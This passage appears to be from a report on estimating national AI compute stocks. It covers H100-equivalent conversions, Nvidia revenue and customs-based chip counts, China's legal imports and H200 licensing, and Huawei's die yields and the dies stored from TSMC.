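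The 16-bit rule favors the 910C because it assumes that both chips run the same 16-bit model, when an H100's owner can usually double the speed by switching to 8 bits. If the model runs in FP8 on the H100 and in FP16 on the 910C, the 910C counts as only 0.39 H100e. Applying that stricter rule to all the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count would halve their total to about 350,000 H100e and lower the combined share of legal imports and Huawei chips from 6% to 4% of the world's stock.

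Epoch AI's rule is still the better default. The 910C can process 8-bit integers, which is enough for some models, and a strict FP8 rule would ignore this. Epoch AI's rule also keeps H100e consistent with TPP. But the choice of rule changes Huawei's total by a factor of two, so anyone publishing an estimate should state which one they used.

Huawei's 950 counts for fewer H100e than the 910C it replaces. It has two logic dies of about 400 square millimeters each, while the 910C has two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield, because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect and Huawei now depends more on SMIC, the Chinese chip manufacturer. An estimator who assumed the newer chip was at least as fast would overstate the compute of a million 950s by nearly 300,000 H100e.

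Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. The 950PR uses cheaper, slower memory and is meant for prefill. The 950DT reads data two and a half times as fast and suits decode. A count of "Ascend 950s" is therefore enough to calculate total H100e, but calculating total memory bandwidth also requires knowing how many chips are of each version.

### Converting China's official exaflops

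The Chinese ministry did not state the precision of its 1,882 exaflops, and the equivalent number of H100s depends heavily on it.

| If the ministry used | H100 speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,882 exaflops equals |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1,979 | 0.95 million H100e |
| 16 bits | 989 | 1.9 million H100e |
| 32 bits, ordinary circuits | 67 | 28 million H100e |

The 32-bit reading is impossible because it would mean China has more AI compute than the world total of about 20 million H100e. Choosing between the other two readings requires more evidence.

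Chinese industry reports usually rate "intelligent computing power" at 16 bits, and outside estimates fit that reading better than an 8-bit one. China's official total for the end of 2025 was 1,590 exaflops, which equals 1.6 million H100e if measured at 16 bits or 0.8 million if measured at 8 bits. Legal imports and Huawei's chips came to about 1.2 million H100e by then, and smuggled chips would raise the total to about 1.8 million. If the official figure were 8-bit, it would omit a third of the legal imports and Huawei chips, even before counting smuggled ones. A 16-bit figure would fall only slightly short of the total with smuggled chips included, and uninstalled or undeclared chips could easily explain the difference.

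So 1.9 million H100e is the best conversion, but it is still an inference, because operators may have reported sparse speeds for some of their chips. The ministry has not published the list of chip models needed to check.

If the official total counts 16-bit operations, that would also help explain why The Star's comparison with the Top500 gave a ratio of 6,000. The Top500 ranks machines by their measured speed on a 64-bit test, and an H100 does only 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. The Star's own conversion to that standard reduces the ratio to between 380 and 730.

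Even that figure is probably too high, because many AI chips have little circuitry for 64-bit arithmetic. An H20 does about 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits but only about one trillion at 64 bits. The 1.5 million H20s could account for 222 of the official exaflops, but they would contribute only about 1.5 by the Top500's standard, which measures 64-bit performance.

The rest of the gap comes mostly from which machines enter the ranking. Besides the supercomputers that China no longer submits, the ranking leaves out most AI data centers, because the companies that run them seldom have a reason to take part. The same is true in the United States, where most AI compute would also count as dark by The Star's method. The US share of the world's stock, 72%, would be about 14,000 exaflops at 16 bits, while the three fastest American machines in the Top500 at the end of 2025 reached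 a combined total of a little over 4 exaflops at 64 bits.

### How the unit changes the gap between Nvidia and Huawei

Epoch AI modeled how much AI compute Huawei could produce in 2026 if it used only high-bandwidth memory made in China. Nvidia's output would be nearly 200 times as large measured by arithmetic speed, but 71 times as large measured by memory bandwidth.

The model multiplies Nvidia's lead in usable HBM by its relative performance per gigabyte. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so the gap in arithmetic is nearly 200 times. Huawei's chips, however, have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's, so the gap in bandwidth is about 71 times. Epoch AI expects the gap in 2028 to be about 100 times in arithmetic and 32 times in bandwidth, as Chinese memory makers expand and Nvidia's chips improve.

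The unit matters less for the chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026, using stockpiled and smuggled HBM and other kinds of memory. Epoch AI puts Nvidia about 25 times ahead in arithmetic performance. Converting Epoch AI's expected mix of Huawei chips by memory bandwidth instead gives about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, which would put Nvidia about 18 times ahead. The two figures are closer because half of Huawei's chips would be 950PRs, which have less than half the H100's bandwidth.

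Measuring compute by memory bandwidth therefore makes China look stronger, both in the chips it has bought and in the chips it makes. But bandwidth is also an incomplete measure of how many users a country can serve, because it ignores memory capacity and how fast chips can exchange data with each other.

### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index estimates how much work a chip can do when running trained models (inference) on a fixed set of tasks. Its unit is the work of one Nvidia GB300, not one H100.

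The index gives very different results from H100e. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that a GB300 scores about 25 times as high as an H100 on the index for agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps. The GB300 has only 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed and about 2.4 times its memory bandwidth.

Part of the difference comes from the way the chips are connected. Nvidia sells the same chip in racks that link 72 and in servers that link eight, and the index rates a chip in the rack about 1.9 times as high as one in the server. Memory capacity probably explains much of the rest. Suppose a model takes up 600 gigabytes. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, which leaves 40 for the contexts of users' conversations. Eight B300s hold about 2,300 gigabytes, which leaves 1,700, more than 40 times as much. Agentic tasks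 build up very long contexts, so a few of them would fill the H100 server's memory, however fast its chips were.

A ratio of 25 is surprisingly large, but some measurements also show a large gap. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a test in which each GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once and each H200 supported 1.4, a ratio of 41. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but larger and faster memory. These are Nvidia's own results with one model, so they are better evidence of a large gap than of a ratio of exactly 41.

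The index also gives a faster growth rate for the world's stock. Over one year, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026). Suppose a country got more chips that year but no better ones, so its 8-bit compute and inference capacity both grew 2.6 times. Its share of the world's compute in H100e would have stayed the same, but its share of inference capacity would have fallen by over 40%.

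That example is close to China's position. Chinese companies cannot legally import GB300 racks, so apart from smuggled and rented chips they have had to rely on H20s, older Nvidia chips and Huawei's. Correcting H100e for memory bandwidth therefore raises China's share, while correcting it with the index probably lowers it. Both corrections are reasonable, so an author could justify choosing whichever unit gave the answer they wanted.

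### The case for and against a single unit

H100e is a practical unit. Manufacturers publish the arithmetic speed of most chips, the figure doesn't change once a chip has shipped, and totals for different chips can be added together. H100e also suits questions about training, where arithmetic is often the bottleneck and regulators set their thresholds in total operations. Unweighted chip counts would be far worse. ChinaTalk responds to a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream chips", a category that includes the controllers in cars and washing machines, which are useless for AI. Rated speed gives these controllers almost no weight, and ChinaTalk calls it "perhaps our best metric of comparison for now".

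ChinaTalk illustrates the limits of H100-equivalents (H100e) with two hypothetical countries that have 2 million H100e each. One has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, tightly connected in a few large data centers. The other has about 7 million chips, most of them weak and spread over many sites. ChinaTalk argues that only the first could train and serve the next generation of leading models, because the second would lose so much time moving data between chips.

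In Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks, each chip's own memory supplies 8 terabytes per second, but the chip can send only 0.9 to others in the rack and about 0.1 to chips in other racks. A developer who replaces one strong chip with five weak ones therefore turns some fast memory traffic into slower network traffic.

ChinaTalk's conclusion is too strong if it means weak chips can never make up the difference. Huawei has built its strategy around very large systems. It already sells one that links 384 chips and plans another with up to 8,192. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in this area, though Huawei has not published the network measurements that would show how well the largest system works.

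Software can matter as much as hardware. Rated speed assumes that every arithmetic circuit is always busy, which never happens. Well-tuned jobs reach perhaps 35 to 50% of rated speed, and poorly tuned ones 10 to 20%. Epoch AI cites tests in which a GB300 rack produced nearly five times as many tokens per chip with one software package as with another. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) reports that software changes between February and May made the same AMD chip run the same model 19 times faster. The first version of the software was evidently very inefficient, so few chips have that much room to improve.

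Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent its own engineers to help, and they still could not complete a training run. ChinaTalk claims that the 910C is slightly worse than the H20 at training. The 910C has about five times the H20's rated speed, so it would have to use its circuits less than a fifth as efficiently as the H20. That is possible for a badly tuned job but unlikely as a general rule. Still, H100e almost certainly overstates what Huawei's chips do today, though the gap could shrink if the software improves.

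A bandwidth unit that counts only HBM fails for chips with a different design, as *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out. An inference chip from Groq has no HBM but moves 150 terabytes per second using memory built into the chip. It would count as zero H100s by HBM bandwidth and about 45 by total bandwidth, and neither is a sensible estimate of its worth.

Inference measures also depend on how fast each user needs an answer. Nexithon Technologies describes tests in which Nvidia's newest rack system produced about 49,000 tokens per second, or 32 per user, when it served 1,536 requests at once. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second, but the total was only about 800. The first total is 61 times the second. Anyone building an index has to choose a point between these extremes, along with a model and a typical task, and the ratings will change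 when those choices go out of date.

The most sensible way to report a national stock is to keep H100e as the common unit and publish the number of chips of each model alongside it. Readers need those counts to work out bandwidth, TPP or a later index, because a total of 2.8 million H100e could consist of a million Blackwell chips or 19 million H20s.

### How to convert a published figure

1. Check whether the figure counts chips or measures speed. If it counts chips, split it by model and multiply each number by the factor for that model. Don't apply one average factor to all the chips of a country or company.
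2. If it measures speed, find the precision. If the source doesn't give one, try 8, 16 and 32 bits and reject any result that is impossible, such as a national total larger than the world's.
3. Check whether the speed is dense or sparse. Divide the total by the number of chips, if known, and compare the result with the manufacturer's specifications. Halve a sparse figure.
4. Divide by 1,979 trillion for 8-bit speeds or 989 trillion for 16-bit speeds. For 4-bit speeds, look up the chip's 8-bit speed instead, since some chips more than double their speed at 4 bits.
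5. If the question is about serving users, calculate the memory bandwidth too, and divide it by 3.35 terabytes per second.

Mistaking a 4-bit speed for a 16-bit one would quadruple the estimate for Huawei's planned system of 8,192 Ascend 950s. The system's total rated speed at 4 bits is about 16.4 exaflops. Dividing that by the H100's 16-bit speed, 989 trillion operations per second, gives about 16,600 H100e. The correct total is about 4,100 H100e, found by dividing the system's 8-bit speed of 8.2 exaflops by the H100's 8-bit speed.

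## Counting chips sold openly: company revenue, prices and customs records

Openly sold chips make up most of the US stock and a large part of China's, and they are the easiest chips to count. Nvidia, the largest seller, rarely discloses how many chips it has shipped, but it reports its revenue from them every quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue by estimated prices to get a number of chips. Google and Amazon mostly keep the chips they design, so counting those chips requires a different method. Estimators then divide the world total between countries, using evidence of who bought the chips or where they crossed a border.

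### From Nvidia's revenue to H100-equivalents

Nvidia splits its data center revenue into compute and networking. Estimators exclude networking, which covers the cables and switches that connect chips. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, data center revenue was $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion was compute. A little of the compute revenue comes from software and cloud services, and Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95 to 99% of it.

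The next step is to split the hardware revenue by chip model. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives often discuss the mix on earnings calls, and they gave unusually useful details for the quarter from February to April 2025. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, about 13% of compute revenue, which puts total compute revenue at about $35 billion. Blackwell chips made up "nearly 70%" of that, or roughly $24 billion. Subtracting the H20 and Blackwell sales, and 3% of the total for software and cloud services, leaves about $5.4 billion for the H100 and H200.

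Dividing each amount by the middle of Epoch AI's price range gives the number of chips. Multiplying that number by the chip model's conversion factor gives H100e.

| Model | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $24.0 billion | $37,200 | 645,000 | 2.53 | 1,632,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.4 billion | $25,600 | 211,000 | 1.00 | 211,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 404,000 | 0.15 | 60,000 |
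| Total | $34.0 billion | | 1,260,000 | | 1,903,000 |

The H20s were about a third of the chips but only 3% of the compute.

An error in the assumed prices causes a similar percentage error in the estimated total. If Blackwell chips cost 10% more than assumed, Nvidia sold about 587,000 of them, and the quarter's total drops by 8% to 1.75 million H100e. Raising all three prices by 10% would lower the total by 9%, and lowering them by 10% would raise it by 11%. Errors of this size are realistic, since Epoch AI's range for Blackwell prices is $33,000 to $42,000.

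An error in the product mix usually matters less. If ten percentage points of compute revenue, or $3.5 billion, came from H100s and H200s instead of Blackwell chips, the total would fall by only 5%, because those chips also provide a good deal of compute for the money. If the same amount came from H20s instead, the total would fall by 10%, since a million dollars buys about 68 H100e of Blackwell chips but only 13 of H20s. That mistake is unlikely for this quarter because Nvidia disclosed its H20 sales in dollars.

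Prices are uncertain mainly because Nvidia sells some chips alone and others inside complete servers. In one cost breakdown, an eight-chip H100 server costs 38% more than the eight chips alone. Dividing all revenue by the price of a bare chip would therefore give too many chips. The error is probably well below 38%, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers, and Nvidia earns nothing from the parts they add.

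Nvidia has disclosed shipment figures that allow one good check of the method. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells outside China. He was counting the two logic dies in each Blackwell separately, so the second figure means 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Converted to H100e, Huang's figures total about 11.6 million and the model's 10.7 million, a difference of 7%.

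Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip, while Epoch AI's revenue split implied about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would have been 5 million chips, a million more than Huang's figure. Epoch AI raised its price estimates partly for this reason, so the close match on Hopper chips is not independent evidence that its model is accurate. Blackwell chips are a better test, and the model's count of those was about 15% too low.

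Dates can also be slightly off. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in January, April, July and October, so Epoch AI spreads the sales across calendar quarters. Nvidia also records a sale when it delivers the chip to its direct customer, often a server maker, so the final owner gets it somewhat later.

### Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves

Google publishes no sales figures for its TPUs, but it pays Broadcom to develop them and arrange their manufacture, and Broadcom reports its AI revenue. In 2025 Broadcom earned about $20 billion in revenue from AI semiconductors. Roughly 65% of that came from custom AI chips, and perhaps 90% of the custom chip revenue came from Google, so Google spent about $12 billion.

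Nobody publishes a price for a TPU either. Epoch AI estimates what one costs to make, by adding up the logic die, memory, packaging and smaller parts, and then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The newest TPU in Epoch AI's model, the v7, costs about $5,000 to make. At a 60% margin it would sell for $12,500, but at 50% it would sell for $10,000 and at 65% for about $14,300. Outside estimates vary as much, with one research firm putting the v7 at $8,000 and another analyst at $13,000. TPU counts are therefore less certain than Nvidia counts, which start from reported prices.

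Estimates of computing power also depend on the mix of chip models sold. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, 65% more than in the previous quarter, but the total computing power shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI, because a larger share of the chips were more powerful models.

Amazon's Trainium chips are even harder to trace, since Amazon does much of the design work itself. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated from data centers that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The correction removed about 720,000 H100e from the world total, more than all the Nvidia compute Chinese customers had openly bought.

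The data center estimate was wrong because it had to assume what share of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were at the sites Epoch AI could see. Two sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1 million of the chips. Assuming that this was 40% of the total gave an estimate of 2.5 million, but the disclosure shows it was more than 70%.

Supply-chain evidence gave a more accurate estimate. Morgan Stanley had forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025, based on how much packaging capacity Amazon had reserved. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024, which implies another 275,000 chips in 2024 and a total of just under 1.4 million. The accuracy was partly luck, since the forecast dated from February 2025, but estimates based on packaging cover every chip, wherever Amazon installs it.

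Researchers can also check the estimates for other companies against component supply. In *AI chip components documentation*, Epoch AI calculates how much memory, packaging and silicon wafer supply would be needed to make the chips it counts, and compares the results with outside estimates of supply. If the chips needed more memory than the industry produced, the chip count would have to be too high.

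### Dividing the total by owner

To estimate who owns Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts with what Nvidia tells investors. For most of 2025, about half of Nvidia's data center revenue came from large cloud companies, which Epoch AI takes to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI then uses analysts' estimates to help divide that revenue among the four. For example, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, which is about 21% of data center revenue.

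Researchers can check estimates of a company's chip purchases against its capital spending, the money it puts into buildings and equipment. Analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before, which is unlikely during an AI building boom. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. It also adds 3 to 6% to the chip counts of the largest buyers because they pay less per chip.

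This method works well for the United States, where a few public companies own most of the compute. The five largest owners held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. CoreWeave and xAI had another 1.4 million H100e, or 7% of the world's 20 million. American companies therefore owned at least 78%, compared with the 72% that Epoch AI found from customs records. Part of the difference probably comes from chips that American companies run in other countries, though the estimates also cover different periods.

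The ownership method is much weaker for everyone else. About a quarter of Nvidia compute belongs to companies that Epoch AI does not list separately. Nvidia says that "sovereign AI", a loose term for national computing projects outside the United States, brought in 15% of its data center revenue in 2025. It names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main sources but doesn't say how much each bought, so its disclosure doesn't provide a figure for France.

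### Dividing the total by customs records

Customs records cover every country that reports its trade, including those whose companies disclose nothing. In October 2026, Epoch AI released its AI Chip Imports explorer, which combines these records with estimates of domestic production. The method relies on factories in Taiwan packaging almost all advanced AI chips, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Taiwan's exports therefore show where most chips go first.

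The same report says that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The United States accounted for 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, up from its 72% average since 2022. Subtracting that average and China's 10% from the total leaves about 18% for all other countries.

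Customs officers classify goods by tariff codes, which are much too broad to identify AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* uses the code for processors and controllers, which also covers the chips in phones, cars and household appliances. World imports under this code fell by 15% in 2023, to $304 billion, even though Nvidia's compute revenue more than tripled in roughly the same year, to $38.9 billion.

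Narrower data, such as these customs records, still give dollar values rather than chip counts. Taiwanese customs recorded $6.45 billion in shipments of GPUs (the usual name for Nvidia's type of AI chip) to Malaysia in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to SemiMedia's *Malaysia becomes critical node in global AI GPU supply chain* (2025). If these were H100 servers at $35,000 per chip, Malaysia received about 184,000 H100e. If they were Blackwell racks at $45,000 per chip, it received about 363,000 H100e. As with the revenue method, the estimator has to find out which models were shipping at the time.

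Re-exports are the other big problem. A chip may go from Taiwan to Malaysia for assembly into a server and then to a data center in Texas. If Malaysia and the United States both count it as an import, it appears twice. Subtracting each country's exports solves this only if the exports are declared, and some are not. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Hong Kong's trade data poses a similar problem because Hong Kong re-exports much of what it imports.

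Customs records can also miscount chips that are traded legally. The US government had Nvidia send H200s bound for China through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A customs count that didn't subtract the onward shipments would credit these chips to the United States.

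### China's legal purchases by model

Chinese companies have openly bought four main Nvidia models: the A100, a standard product, and the A800, H800 and H20, which were versions for China. The China-only models brought in around 15% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue while their sale was legal, but the US government later banned each of them.

ChinaTalk's estimates for the A100 and H20, together with its total, give the following breakdown.

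| Model | Main period of legal sale | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800, H800 and any AMD chips | Late 2022 to October 2023 | Uncertain | About 174,000 |
| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
| Total | | | 460,000 |

The middle row is what remains after subtracting the other two from the total. It is hard to convert into a number of chips without knowing the mix of A800s and H800s. However, an H800 has about three times the computing power of an A800 and cost about three times as much. A billion dollars bought roughly 100,000 A800s at $10,000 each or 33,000 H800s at $30,000 each, and either purchase comes to about 32,000 or 33,000 H100e. An estimator who knows how much Chinese customers spent can therefore estimate the computing power they bought with only a rough idea of how they divided the money.

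Nvidia's revenue supports the H20 figure. H20s brought in about 13% of its compute revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, or $13.3 billion. At Epoch AI's middle price of $12,200, that corresponds to 1.09 million chips, and the 404,000 sold in the next quarter bring the total to 1.49 million. But H20 prices are also uncertain, and across Epoch AI's price ranges the same revenue corresponds to between 1.24 million and 1.79 million chips. With everything else held fixed, that would put China's legal total between about 420,000 and 505,000 H100e.

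Epoch AI's median estimate of legal Nvidia purchases is 400,000 H100e, 60,000 less than ChinaTalk's total. Part of the gap is probably due to starting dates, since Epoch AI counts from 2022 and ChinaTalk includes A100s sold in the two years before. The two totals are only 2.0% and 2.3% of the world's 20 million H100e.

### The H200 in 2026

Forecasting China's legal purchases is much harder than counting past ones, because either the US or the Chinese government can stop them. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing license applications individually, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Exporters had to show, among other things, that the sales would not reduce manufacturing capacity for American customers.

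ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries only in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's US license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Those chips would count toward China's total by ownership but not by location.

Even Nvidia was still forecasting no data center revenue from China at the end of August, as Stan reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026), but it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that these shipments had stopped. She gave no reason and did not say whether they would resume.

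At Epoch AI's 2025 price of about $25,600, $2.4 billion buys around 94,000 H200s. That is far fewer than the 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, which would be worth about $15 billion. Nvidia may still own many of those chips, since it records revenue only on delivery, or intermediaries may have bought them in sales that Nvidia attributed to another country. The figure of 600,000 may also be too high, as it came from two unnamed people, whereas the revenue figure comes from Nvidia's accounts.

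Few of the chips seem to have reached Chinese data centers. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford 2026) cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000 H200s. That suggests a total in the tens of thousands, which fits the revenue much better than the Hong Kong figure does. For a count of legal purchases, the best-supported addition for 2026 is 94,000 H100e, which would raise ChinaTalk's total by a fifth, to about 550,000.

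Early in 2026, Erich Grunewald, who writes about export controls in the newsletter The Substrate, forecast that China would import H200s equivalent to 230,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s, with an interval from 0 to 300,000. At about 2.5 H200s per B300, that is around 580,000 H200s, with an interval from 0 to about 760,000. The central estimate is close to the top of the interval because the outcome depended mainly on whether both governments would allow the trade. If they did, China would buy several hundred thousand chips, but if either government blocked it, China would get almost none.

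Whether the forecast was right depends on what counts as an import. The reported Hong Kong stock almost exactly matches his central estimate, but the sales in Nvidia's accounts are only about a sixth of it. Better data on Chinese demand or Nvidia's production would not have helped much, because Chinese companies wanted the chips and Nvidia could make them. Forecasters do better to estimate the flow under each possible policy and the probability of each policy. This is also true for 2027, because Nvidia's latest forecast includes no licensed sales to China, but if the 600,000 chips exist and Beijing lets them in, China's legal stock could roughly double without Nvidia making another H200.

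## Chinese chip production: wafers, yield and dies stored from TSMC

Company accounts help less with Chinese chips than with Nvidia's. Cambricon, a chip designer listed in Shanghai, reports how many chips it makes and sells, and Epoch AI calculates from those figures that the company sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025. Huawei makes several times as many AI chips but doesn't publish its sales. Estimates of its 2025 output, which come from leaked plans, unnamed sources and calculations based on factory capacity, range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips.

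### From wafers to finished chips

A chip factory prints many logic dies side by side on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters wide, and then cuts them apart. An analyst who knows how many wafers the factory processes can estimate how many AI chips come out:

chips per year = wafers per month × 12 × share of wafers used for AI chips × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

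Die yield is the share of dies that work. Packaging yield is the share of packages that work after the dies and memory are joined, which Epoch AI assumes is 80% for Huawei. The Ascend 910B uses one die per chip, and the 910C and 950 each use two. The 910C is essentially two 910B processors in one package (TrendForce 2025, citing Reuters).

The number of dies per wafer depends on geometry. For a die with an area of A square millimeters, a standard approximation is:

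dies per wafer = 70,686 ÷ A − 942 ÷ √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The formula gives 80 dies per wafer for the 910C and 143 for the 950, whose dies are smaller.

Die yield is harder to estimate. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the chance that a die escapes them all shrinks exponentially as the die gets larger:

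die yield = e^(−die area × defect density)

Epoch AI illustrates how yield falls with die size using Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, which measures 137 square millimeters. It assumes that 70% of these chips work, which implies an average of one defect per 384 square millimeters of silicon. At that defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work. The table applies the same defect density to Huawei's AI chips.

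| | Kirin phone chip | Ascend 950 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die area (square millimeters) | 137 | 400 | 665 |
| Dies per wafer | 459 | 143 | 80 |
| Die yield | 70% | 35% | 18% |
| Good dies per wafer | 321 | 50 | 14 |
| Finished AI chips per wafer | – | 20 | 6 |

A wafer holds 1.8 times as many dies for the 950 as for the 910C, and yields 3.6 times as many working ones. Although each 950 has less computing power than a 910C, a wafer of 950s would supply more than twice the total computing power of a wafer of 910Cs.

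Small changes in yield have a large effect on annual output. At the yield in the table, a factory using 10,000 wafers a month for 910Cs would make about 680,000 chips a year, and each extra percentage point of die yield would add 38,000. If 75% of phone chips worked instead of 70%, the lower defect density this implies would raise the 910C's die yield to 25% and its output to 950,000. If only 65% of phone chips worked, output would fall to about 475,000.

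The exponential law somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies because real defects tend to cluster, leaving more dies with none. A common formula that assumes moderate clustering gives a 26% yield for the 910C instead of 18%, based on the same 70% phone-chip yield. Manufacturers can also sell a die with a defect if they switch off the damaged part.

### Reports of SMIC's yields

SMIC, which makes logic dies for Huawei, has to use older equipment because export restrictions stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet machines, the most advanced tools for printing circuits. Older machines can print 7-nanometer-class chips, which are at least two generations behind the ones Nvidia uses now, by exposing each wafer several times. The extra exposures cause more defects, as heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* explains.

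Public yield figures come from unnamed sources and analysts' judgments, and it is often unclear which chip they describe. In 2023, before Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometer SMIC chip, a Nomura analyst told Nikkei that the process was believed to yield about 50%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Breakthrough 7nm Chips Projected at 50% Yield*. If that was the yield for a chip the size of the Kirin 9020, only about 3% of 910C dies would have worked.

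Reported yields can be ambiguous. A Korean report on Huawei's 910B can be translated to mean either that four out of five processors were unusable or that four out of five had defects but could still be used with some cores disabled. Tom's Hardware doubted the first reading in *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* because a 20% yield would make production uneconomic.

The most cited yield for the 910C is nearly 40%, which the Financial Times reported early in 2025 from industry sources. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, add that Huawei was aiming for 60%. TechPowerUp, summarizing the same story, put the yield a year earlier at 20%. A Mizuho analyst estimated a lower yield for SMIC in 2025, about 30%, in a note quoted by Wccftech, but the quoted passage doesn't explain how he reached that figure.

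| 910C die yield | Origin of the figure | Phone-chip yield it implies | 910Cs a year from 10,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Epoch AI's illustration | 70% | 680,000 |
| 20% | Financial Times sources, for a year earlier | 72% | 770,000 |
| 30% | Mizuho analyst, 2025 | 78% | 1.15 million |
| 40% | Financial Times sources, early 2025 | 83% | 1.54 million |
| 60% | Huawei's reported goal | 90% | 2.30 million |

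The reports for 2025 alone therefore imply annual output of 1.15 million to 1.54 million dies from the same number of wafers. The 40% might instead be the yield of finished chips. With a packaging yield of 80%, the die yield would then be 50% and output would be 1.92 million dies.

In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (July 2025), Blablová and Rahman compare reported yields of under 50% at SMIC with 90% at TSMC, but caution that yield depends on the design. Under the yield law, a process that gets 90% on phone chips would get only 60% on 910C dies. Using TSMC's 90% for phone chips as the benchmark for the 910C would therefore make SMIC look worse than it is.

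Evidence from 2026 is less direct. Epoch AI's 70% figure is an assumption, and Huawei's move to smaller dies suggests that large ones were still a problem when it designed the 950. Claims about SMIC's newer 5-nanometer process are weaker still. Wccftech reports that one tipster put its yield between 60% and 70%, and that another, citing an undisclosed source in China, accused him of making it up.

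### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

Despite US export controls, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The dies fit both the 910B and the 910C, so Huawei did not have to rely on SMIC for its 2024 and 2025 chips. TSMC officially made them for another Chinese company, Sophgo, and maintains that it complied with all regulations. Epoch AI puts Huawei's purchases through Sophgo at roughly $500 million.

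The stockpile consisted of dies, although a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) describes it as nearly three million "chips". Each 910C needs two dies and some packages fail, so 2.9 million dies would make about 1.16 million 910Cs.

The dies stored from TSMC were still enough to cover every Ascend that Patel and colleagues think Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025, so in principle SMIC could have contributed none. They estimate shipments of 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain about 2 million logic dies, and making them would have used about 2.5 million, including dies lost in failed packages.

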